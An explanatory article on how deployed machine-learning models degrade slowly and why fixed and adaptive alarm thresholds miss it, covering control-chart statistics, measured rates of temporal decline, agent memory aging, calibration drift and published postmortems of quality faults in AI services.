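# Slow performance decline in deployed machine-learning systems, and why fixed and adaptive alarm thresholds miss it

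## What is gradual degradation, and how is a deployed model monitored?

Gradual degradation is a slow, lasting loss of quality in a machine-learning model that is already in use. Developers train a model on past data, test it, and then use it on new cases, for example to flag card fraud, read X-rays or rank search results. The test measures the model's quality only at launch. Afterwards the cases change, engineers alter the software around the model, and sometimes a supplier replaces the model itself. The share of wrong outputs can then rise slowly for months without a sudden failure.

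Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a deployed model's performance to catch gradual degradation, and its methods are unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists setting performance baselines and thresholds among the field's gaps, and detecting degradation and drift among its barriers.

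### Performance, shift and degradation

A monitor needs a number to follow. The usual starting point is a loss function ℓ, which scores one output f(x) against the correct answer y; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, define the performance of a deployed model at time t as its expected loss,

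R_t = E[ℓ(f(x_t), y_t)],

which is the average loss over the inputs the model could meet at that time. With 0-or-1 scoring, R_t is the error rate. R_0 is its value under the conditions in which the developers validated the model. Degradation is a rise of R_t above R_0 that lasts. Zhang and colleagues count a rise as harmful only when it exceeds a tolerance that the operator picks in advance, and they apply the tolerance to the average of R since launch. That average moves more slowly than R_t itself: when the error has climbed evenly from 8% to 10%, its average since launch is only 9%.

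A model's error varies from day to day, so a rise has to persist before it suggests degradation. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, borrow a distinction from hospital quality control between common-cause variation, the predictable scatter of a system that works as intended, and special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the system. A special cause may affect a single observation, or it may persist and lower performance for a long time. They write that detecting a persistent one typically requires analyzing a stream of observations rather than each one individually.

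R_t changes when the data change, even if the model stays the same. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of input X and correct answer Y occurs. It factors as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

- A shift in the inputs (covariate shift) changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
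- A shift in the label frequencies (label shift) changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector whose training data contain 0.1% pneumonia cases and which, come January, marks 5% of patients as ill.
- A shift in the relation of input to label changes P(Y|X). In an example from Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, new strains of an illness change which disease a given set of symptoms points to.

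The kinds of shift overlap, since a change in label frequencies can also alter P(Y|X). For example, Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic. Papers also use the terms inconsistently. Khan and Sadaoui use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses it only for a change in P(Y|X). "Distribution shift" covers all of these changes.

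A shift does not always cause degradation. For example, a classifier that sorts messages might get 20% of complaints wrong but only 5% of everything else. If complaints make up a fifth of the traffic, its overall error is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. If their share grows to a third, the overall error rises to 10%, even though the error rate for each kind of message is unchanged. A shift toward fewer complaints would lower the overall error.

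For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should respond to harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed performance. That distortion is arguably the mildest to a human eye, so a person inspecting the inputs would have worried about a different one.

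Changes also differ in how they arrive, and Khan and Sadaoui distinguish four patterns. In sudden drift, a new state replaces the old one at a definite moment, as when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior. In gradual drift, the old and new states coexist for a while as the new one takes a growing share. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states with no clear boundary between old and new, as when fraudsters move step by step from stolen cards to bots. In recurrent drift, an earlier state returns, such as holiday shopping.

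For monitoring, slow drift includes both gradual and incremental drift. The change is spread over many monitoring periods, and each step is smaller than the normal noise in the measurement. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first cases from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise, and that a drift made of very small differences shows up only over a longer period. Recurrence also complicates detection because the rising half of a seasonal cycle looks the same as the start of a lasting decline.

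### The monitoring loop

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, divides monitoring into a loop of six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond.

The operator first chooses a metric. Software teams already track error codes, response times and availability, but these measure only whether the system responded and how quickly. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 53% of verifiable public AI incidents were silent, and a language-model system can pass all three standard checks while giving one group of users systematically wrong answers. The metric therefore has to measure output quality, and the error rate is the simplest choice.

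R_t is an average over all the inputs the model might receive, so nobody can observe it directly. The operator instead estimates it from an audit sample, a random selection of live outputs that people or a trusted procedure then grade. The selection has to be random because grading only the outputs that users complained about would overstate the error, and grading only those where the model was confident would probably understate it. In many applications the correct answers also come late or not at all, so operators need other methods.

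The monitor then compares the estimate with a reference, the past performance that counts as "normal". The threshold, or alarm limit, is how far the estimate may move from that reference before the monitor raises an alarm. The classic method is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in factory quality control. It plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement falls more than three standard errors from its mean under stable conditions. For proportions such as an error rate, the limits come from the binomial distribution, as Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) explain in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*. An operator can also set a limit without a reference. Podkopaev and Ramdas contrast a warning at 5% below training accuracy with a warning whenever accuracy drops below 80%.

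The last step is responding to an alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a written plan for the response, which may be a full stop and investigation or only closer attention. Feng and colleagues recommend that hospital staff look for the root cause before deciding on any correction. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists investigation, repair of the data pipeline and retraining as the usual outcomes. Some systems skip the investigation and, as in the general algorithm that Khan and Sadaoui describe, go straight from detecting drift to retraining on recent data. Either way, the monitoring loop starts again with the next sample.

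### A running example

Suppose graders check 500 randomly chosen outputs of a model every day. The model's true error rate is 8% at launch and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day.

| Day | True error rate | Expected wrong outputs in 500 | Rise since launch, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00% | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.02% | 40.1 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 8.6% | 43 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 50 | 1.6 |
| 365 | 15.3% | 76.5 | 6.0 |

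By the end of the year, the model makes nearly twice as many mistakes as it did at launch. Few operators would accept such an increase overnight, but it happens gradually, with one extra wrong output in the sample every ten days.

Chance alone moves the count far more than that. The standard deviation σ of the daily estimate is

σ = sqrt(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) ≈ 0.0121,

or 1.21 percentage points, some sixty times the daily change. Comparing today with yesterday is therefore close to useless: leaving ties aside, the later day shows the higher error about 50.5% of the time. More grading helps only slowly, because σ shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To bring σ down to 0.02 points, graders would have to check about 1.84 million outputs a day.

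An alarm limit set 3σ above the launch error rate is 8% + 3 × 1.21%, or about 11.6%. The alarm sounds when graders find at least 59 wrong outputs out of 500.

### False alarms and detection delay

A limit can fail by raising a false alarm, when the model's performance has not changed, or by raising an alarm too late. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. The average run length, which is the mean number of monitoring periods before an alarm, measures how rare false alarms are when performance is unchanged and how quickly the alarm responds after a lasting change.

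If each check is independent and has probability α of a false alarm, the average run length without a change is 1/α. For a normally distributed measurement with limits 3σ above and below the mean, α is 0.0027, and *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the resulting rate as one false alarm in about 370 points. A monitor of degradation needs only the upper limit, which halves α and raises the average run length to about 741 days. The exact binomial distribution for 500 outputs has a slightly heavier upper tail than the normal curve, which reduces the average run length to roughly 520 days.

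Checking a model repeatedly raises the chance of at least one error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard statistical bound with a 10% chance of error at any single check. When they recomputed it as new data came in, the chance that it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%.

Lowering the limit to 2σ above launch error, or 10.4%, would make the alarm respond sooner. If the example model's error jumped to 10% and stayed there, the alarm would take about three days on average to sound with the 2σ limit, compared with about nine with the 3σ limit. But the 2σ limit would also produce a false alarm about once every 44 days while the model was healthy. Because the readings of a healthy model and a slightly worse one overlap, lowering the limit causes more false alarms and raising it slows detection.

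Cleverer statistics can soften this trade but cannot abolish it. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, set out a lower bound that applies to every detection method. If the average run length without a change must be at least γ, then for large γ the average delay, taken at the least favorable moment for the change to begin, is at least about

ln γ / I,

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how clearly one period's data after the change differ from data before it. Rarer false alarms mean a larger γ and a longer delay. The logarithm makes this cheap for large changes and expensive for small ones. In the example, a jump from 8% to 10% gives I ≈ 1.27 per daily sample, so with γ = 741 the bound is around five days. For a jump from 8% to 9%, I falls to about 0.33 and the bound rises to some 20 days. Half the change takes roughly four times as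 long to find. These figures are approximate, since the bound is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths, and they concern sudden jumps, where the full change is present from the first day. More labels per day would raise I and so shorten the delay at the same rate of false alarms.

The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of false and missed alarms. Researchers usually evaluate charts at a run length of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise practitioners to choose their own figure by weighing false alarms against missed ones. They cite Wang and Zwetsloot's system for monitoring dengue-related mosquito counts, which allowed one false alarm in ten years.

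When drift is slow, the delay before an alarm can be measured from the start of the drift or from the day the error becomes unacceptable. The example model starts to decline on day 0, but nothing is worth acting on that day. If its operator can tolerate an error of up to 10%, an alarm on day 130 comes 130 days after the drift began and 30 days after the error became unacceptable. Both measures are legitimate, but a reported delay is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which one was used.

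### Two choices of reference

Using the 11.6% limit means assuming that launch performance is the right reference, which is one of two common choices. With a fixed threshold, the operator measures the error once, at launch or on a validation sample, and doesn't change the limit afterwards. For the example model, the reference stays at 8% and the limit at 11.6% throughout deployment.

The alternative is an adaptive threshold, which the system recomputes from recent performance. *MOSS* (2026) describes such a monitor for search and recommendation systems. Every four hours, it compares the current score with a weighted average of the past seven days. A second check compares the seven-day average with a 30-day one. For the example model, a simple version would use the mean of the last 30 daily error rates as the reference, set the limit 3σ above it, and recalculate both every morning.

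## How fast do models decline when the world changes?

The model in the running example loses 7.3 percentage points of accuracy in a year, an invented rate that falls within the range researchers have measured. Some models lose almost nothing over several years and a few lose more than the example does, depending on the task, the type of model and the metric. The best-known statistic on the subject, that 91% of models degrade, doesn't measure how fast they degrade.

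### The 91% figure

The statistic comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), by Vela, Sharp and colleagues. They tested four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) on 32 datasets. Two datasets held weather records from Basel, four held waiting times at outpatient facilities, 15 held departure delays at US airports and 11 held stock prices. Every model predicted a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. The team chose data without abrupt changes and kept only the model-dataset pairs that predicted well at the start.

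They then simulated deployments. In each run, they trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. They measured degradation as a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE),

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

so a value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means that its squared error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings, but they don't state how far E_rel had to rise, or for how long, to count as degradation. The figure therefore doesn't measure the size or speed of the decline. It also can't be generalized to all deployed AI, because airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets and the study includes no classifiers, image models or language models. Training on a single year of data probably affected the result too, since on the weather data, a neural network trained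 on only three months had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

The study is more useful on the shape of decline. On one dataset, the neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then its accuracy fell steeply, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that degradation is separate from data drift. That seems too strong, because a frozen model's expected loss depends only on the data it receives, so if the loss rose, something in the data must have changed. Their results do support the narrower claim that the visible size of a drift is a poor guide to how much a particular model's performance will decline.

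In one analysis, a model counts as accurate while E_rel stays below 2. The running example would meet that standard all year, since its error rises from 8% to 15.3%, a ratio of 1.9.

### Yearly and monthly decline in language models

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, did measure a rate. They took GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eight tasks with dated examples. For each test period t, they trained separate copies on data from different periods t′ and recorded the score S(t′→t). The cost of stale training is the gap to a copy trained on the test period itself:

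S(t→t) − S(t′→t).

They reversed the sign of this gap for copies trained on earlier data, so that the gaps on both sides of t lie along one line, and fitted the line by least squares. Its slope, averaged over all test periods, is the temporal-degradation score. A score of 1 means that performance falls by about one point for each further time step between training and test.

| Task | Points lost per time step | Correlation with the time gap |
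|---|---|---|
| Guess a politician's party from a tweet | 7.72 | 0.98 |
| Guess a news article's publisher | 5.46 | 0.85 |
| Summarize news | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Classify how a news article frames its subject | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Classify names in tweets | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Guess the star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 | 0.30 |

For every task except summaries, the points are F1, a 0-to-100 score that combines missed cases and false alarms. For summaries, they measure overlap with a human summary. Each time step in the party and Yelp tasks is a year. The running example's decline of 7.3 points a year is therefore close to the fastest Luu and colleagues found, though an F1 point is not exactly a point of error rate. If the example model declined at the Yelp rate, its expected error would take about 14 years to reach the 11.6% alarm limit.

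This degradation score differs from the drop an operator would observe. A copy trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on the party task in 2015 and 48.4 in 2020, a fall of 43 points. A copy trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 test, so about 13 of the 43 points reflect a harder test rather than stale training. The degradation score excludes those 13 points, but a monitor following the 2015 model would record all 43. Retraining can recover only the part of the fall that comes from staleness.

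Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, repeated the yearly measurement on T5, a family of language models from Google, and again found a roughly linear decline. They also trained 58 small models, each on one month of news from 2012 to 2016, and tested every model on all 58 months. Each model did best on its own month and relatively well on the same calendar month in other years, so at this scale performance doesn't decline steadily as the time between training and test data grows.

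### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 and T5 are far weaker than current models, but newer work finds the same yearly pattern. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models from scratch on single years of web text. Like Luu and colleagues, they compared each model with one trained on the test year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap in years, and faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as is the case for every deployed model.

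They also ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks. Accuracy at predicting citations in scientific papers fell as the papers became more recent, but accuracy on questions about news articles rose with more recent articles. The news articles end in 2020, long before GPT-5.6 appeared, so these results show how accuracy varies with the date of the material, not how it changed after the model's release. Still, no single rate of decline can describe a model, because even the direction of change can differ between tasks. Scores also become less useful for prediction as they age. On a coding benchmark, year-old scores predicted the next month's result with more than twice the error of month-old scores.

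A model can be out of date on the day it launches. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models write correct code for successive versions of software libraries. Accuracy is flat across versions for functions that stay the same, but it falls toward the newest versions for functions that change, even for models such as GPT-5.5 whose training data extend past every version in the test. For models whose training data end partway through the range of versions, accuracy on changing functions fell 4.8 points across versions released before the data ended and a further 8.3 points across those released afterward. The paper attributes the decline toward the newest versions to how little code used them when developers collected the training data. If so, a coding assistant would get worse as its users upgraded their libraries.

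Researchers disagree on whether stronger models decline faster. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured how well models predicted newly published text and found that larger and newer models tended to decline more. In *LibEvoBench*, three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model started at different levels but declined almost identically. The *LibEvoBench* comparison is cleaner because its three models share their training data, whereas *Is Your LLM Outdated?* compared models from many developers. However, *LibEvoBench* covers only one model family and one kind of task.

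The form of the test also affects the result. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific papers published over 26 months. Eight leading models showed no decline on papers that appeared after their training data ended, but a decline appeared when the same papers were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. Similarly, a decline that earlier work had reported on a coding benchmark disappeared when a language model reworded the questions. One possible reason is that models had memorized the wording of older items, which would inflate early scores and make later performance look worse by comparison. A measured decline on a public benchmark is weak evidence about a live system unless other forms of the test also show a decline.

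Outside language models, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detectors over four successive time windows. The unchanged detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained detector scored 0.22 in the last window, so retraining on newer data recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Agents that change without retraining

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, often keeps a memory of earlier conversations. Its answers can then get worse even though the model's weights haven't changed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for measuring this decline. The researchers gave agents 50 generated conversations, or sessions, in order. The user stated the facts in the first eight sessions, and the researchers asked the same questions about them at ten points between sessions 8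 and 50. They made more than 400 runs across six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models.

They separate four mechanisms and measure each differently:

- **Compression** happens when the agent rewrites its memory to save space and drops details. The measure is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50.
- **Interference** happens when a fact is still stored but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory.
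- **Revision** errors happen when a fact has changed and the agent gives an outdated value. The measure is the share of changed facts answered with the wrong version.
- **Maintenance** losses follow an operation on the agent, here replacing the model that writes its memory. The measure is the extra share of facts lost compared with a run without the replacement.

The table gives the losses for five of the memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

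| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | does not apply |
| MemoryOS (search over extracted entries) | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Repeated consolidation | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

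No memory system did best on all four. Systems that store everything lose no facts but often return old versions of them. Systems that condense their memory keep up with changes but lose facts that stayed the same. The maintenance figures varied widely between runs, so only the larger differences in them are meaningful.

A stronger model helps only with the steps it performs. When the agents could see the full history, accuracy on the facts fell from 93% to 8% with the older GPT-4o mini, but only from about 100% to 94% with GPT-6 Luna. With search over the raw history, accuracy fell 37 points with both models because the search didn't return the right passage.

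The kind of error matters as much for monitoring as the number of errors. As similar facts accumulated, the agent with raw-history search rarely said it did not know. Instead, it increasingly gave a well-formed reply containing someone else's value. Zhu, Ro and colleagues call this finding only indicative, because their instructions asked for a bare name or number, which discouraged "unknown" as an answer.

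AgingBench measures time in sessions rather than days and uses synthetic conversations, so it gives no yearly rate. But in a service that keeps users' stored memories, the average history grows longer every month. Losses of this kind would then appear in an audit sample as slow drift, even if users' questions never changed.

### Calibration can drift while ranking holds

Whether a decline is visible depends on the metric. Hospital risk models are a good example because hospitals judge them on both ranking ability and calibration. The usual measure of ranking ability is the c-statistic, also called AUROC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the event than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual event rates. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten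 patients given a 10% risk has the event.

Davis and colleagues (2017) built models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from the records of US veterans admitted in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the c-statistic stayed around 0.75. Over the same period the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk, which a hospital tracking only the c-statistic would have missed.

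The c-statistic misses such a change because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model multiplied every patient's risk by 1.2, the order and the c-statistic would stay the same. Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the predictions. It wouldn't affect a ward that always reviews its 20 highest-risk patients, but a ward that reviews everyone above a 10% risk would review more and more patients who don't need it, and its error rate would rise.

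The gap can become large. The same paper describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%.

Recent studies show the same pattern. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tests a model of severe tooth loss, frozen in 2016, on later rounds of a US health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases, which had at first matched the prediction, was 21% below it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged AI systems in one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. For one that predicts patient deterioration, AUROC fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months of use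 and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71.

Calibration does not always give the clearer signal of decline. In Kopanitsa's imaging system, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, the largest drop of the four, while the calibration slope fell less than in the other three. Repairing calibration also may not restore accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports on three surgical-risk models from 2014 to 2023, for which a monitoring system triggered recalibration two, four and six times. The updates kept calibration stable for the models of death and pneumonia, but their accuracy did not recover.

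### Feedback through training data

A model can also change its own future data. If developers train the next version partly on the current version's outputs, any fault in those outputs becomes an example for the new version to imitate. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of outputs and each round of retraining makes it 10% more common. After seven rounds it appears in just under 2% of outputs, though no single round adds more than about 0.2 percentage points.

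OpenAI has documented one such loop. With GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins and other creatures in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that was meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality and accidentally favored creature metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the rewarded outputs contained the habit, some outputs went into later fine-tuning data, and the next models mentioned creatures more readily, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

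The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did. This difference would not have shown up in an overall count. A verbal tic is a mild fault, so the case is better evidence for the loop than for the harm it can do. But the conditions for larger loops exist. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text over two web collections used to train language models. Its estimates were flat until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then rose sharply.

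### Steady, seasonal and stepwise decline

Steady decline is the best-supported pattern. In seven of the eight tasks that Luu and colleagues studied, the loss grew with the time gap (correlation above 0.5). Thomas and colleagues found smooth growth in all three of their web collections, and Kopanitsa describes the decline of his clinical systems as gradual rather than abrupt.

Researchers can see seasonal changes in performance if they measure often enough. Like the monthly news models, the pneumonia model in *Emerging algorithmic bias* varied in accuracy with the season, even though its developers had made the month of surgery available as an input. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors of some airport and hospital models whose original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

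Stepwise decline usually follows an identifiable event, such as a software release or an organizational change. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports a severe example. After the center reorganized its staff, models trained on basic inputs from before the change had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38, which is worse than chance, because the signs that had predicted an abandoned call now predicted the opposite. Models trained on data from after the change scored 0.72 to 0.77.

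None of these studies measures how often each pattern occurs across deployed systems, and their designs favor steady decline. Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, and Kopanitsa left out systems that their operators had retrained or adjusted. Yearly averages also hide seasonal changes and can make a sudden jump in error look like steady decline. If a model's error jumps by two points on July 1, that year's average rises by one point and the next year's by another.

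A seasonal rise in error can also be nearly as fast as a lasting decline in performance. If a model's error moves one point above and below its mean over a year, it climbs by up to 0.017 points a day, compared with 0.02 points a day for the lasting decline in the running example.

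## How do infrastructure changes and updates lower quality without an outage?

A model can lose quality even when users send the same kinds of requests, because engineers keep changing the system around it. They move requests between servers, switch to faster numerical routines, edit the model's standing instructions, and deploy new releases. A mistake in any of these changes can make answers worse while the service responds at its usual speed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has published detailed accounts of two such incidents.

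### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that runs Claude. Anthropic serves the model on three kinds of chip, through its own interface and two cloud platforms, so engineers have to check each change on several implementations.

The first fault, in routing, began on August 5, when the system started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message, and some had many because follow-up messages tended to go to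 the same server as the message before. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

The second fault began on August 25, when engineers deployed a bad configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

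The third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The TPU servers computed token probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler ran some steps in 32-bit. The steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching problems. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on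 Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases them to a small trial group. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A trial release could have done little about the routing fault, which at first affected less than 1% of requests and grew only when engineers made a separate change.

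Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but at first their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Staff did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change. The routing fault had existed for 30 days when the fix arrived.

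Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It added tests for unexpected characters and planned better tools for tracing users' reports. It also replaced the approximate token-selection routine with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

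Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the second incident to faults in Claude Code and two related products, not in the underlying models. It reports that the programming interface (API) through which other developers use Claude was unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic made the change knowing from internal tests that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

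On March 26, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing already processed text stored in its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.

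The third change was an instruction added on April 16 to offset the wordiness of the new Opus 4.7 model. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

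Testing failed for a different reason in each case. Tests of the effort setting measured a loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered to users. The evaluations of the prompt were too narrow. The caching bug got through human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

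As in 2025, the investigation began with users' reports, which staff at first had trouble distinguishing from ordinary complaints. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also plans to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to give any change that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and then a gradual release.

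### How separate faults can look like a steady decline

Each of the six changes began on a definite day and affected only part of the traffic. The effect of such faults on average quality is simple to calculate. If fault i reaches a share s_i of requests and raises their error rate by d_i, and no request meets two faults, the overall error rises by

Σ s_i d_i.

In the running example, a fault that affected 0.8% of requests would put about four affected outputs in each day's sample of 500. Even if it made all of them wrong, the overall error rate would rise by 0.7 points, less than the daily noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.21 points. A fault that affected 16% of requests and doubled their error rate would add 1.3 points, about one standard deviation.

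A series of such faults could produce the example's whole decline. Suppose that every 50 days a new fault affects another 5% of requests and raises their error from 8% to 28%, and nobody repairs it. Each fault adds 1 point to the overall error, so the true error climbs in steps at an average of 0.02 points a day, the same rate as in the example. Because each step is smaller than the noise, a daily chart would look much like that of a smooth decline.

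The steps would be clearer if the operator charted each slice of traffic separately. A slice with 5% of the traffic contributes 25 outputs to the daily sample, and about 2 of them are normally wrong. After the fault, the expected number of wrong outputs is 7, which is above the 3σ limit for that slice. But the operator has to define the slice before knowing where the fault will be, and charting more slices produces more false alarms. With 20 slices of this size, an alarm set at 7 wrong outputs would sound falsely about once every 18 days.

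Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also complained of a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team attributed it to a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behavior over time, some of them encouraged by new features. The team found no single large fault that would explain the decline.

These accounts are good evidence that small faults overlap, since the companies could inspect their own systems. They are weaker evidence of how quality declined over time, because Anthropic's postmortems give no daily error rates. Engineers also repaired some faults while others were still active, so average quality may have risen at times as well as fallen.

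### Small losses across releases

Updates can also lower quality when every release passes its test. If a developer accepts any release whose error rate is at most 1 point above the previous release's, ten releases that are each 0.5 points worse than the last will all pass, and together they will raise the error rate by 5 points.

| Release | True error | Points worse than the previous release | Points worse than the launch release |
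|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8.0% | | |
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 13.0% | 0.5 | 5.0 |

All ten releases pass, and together they lose 5 points. With one release every 25 days, the decline is 0.02 points a day, as in the running example. Comparing each release with the one before it is a form of adaptive threshold, because the reference changes whenever the developer accepts a release.

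If the developer instead keeps the launch release and compares every candidate with it, the first two releases pass and the third fails. As long as the test measures the gap accurately, the total loss cannot exceed 1 point, however many releases follow.

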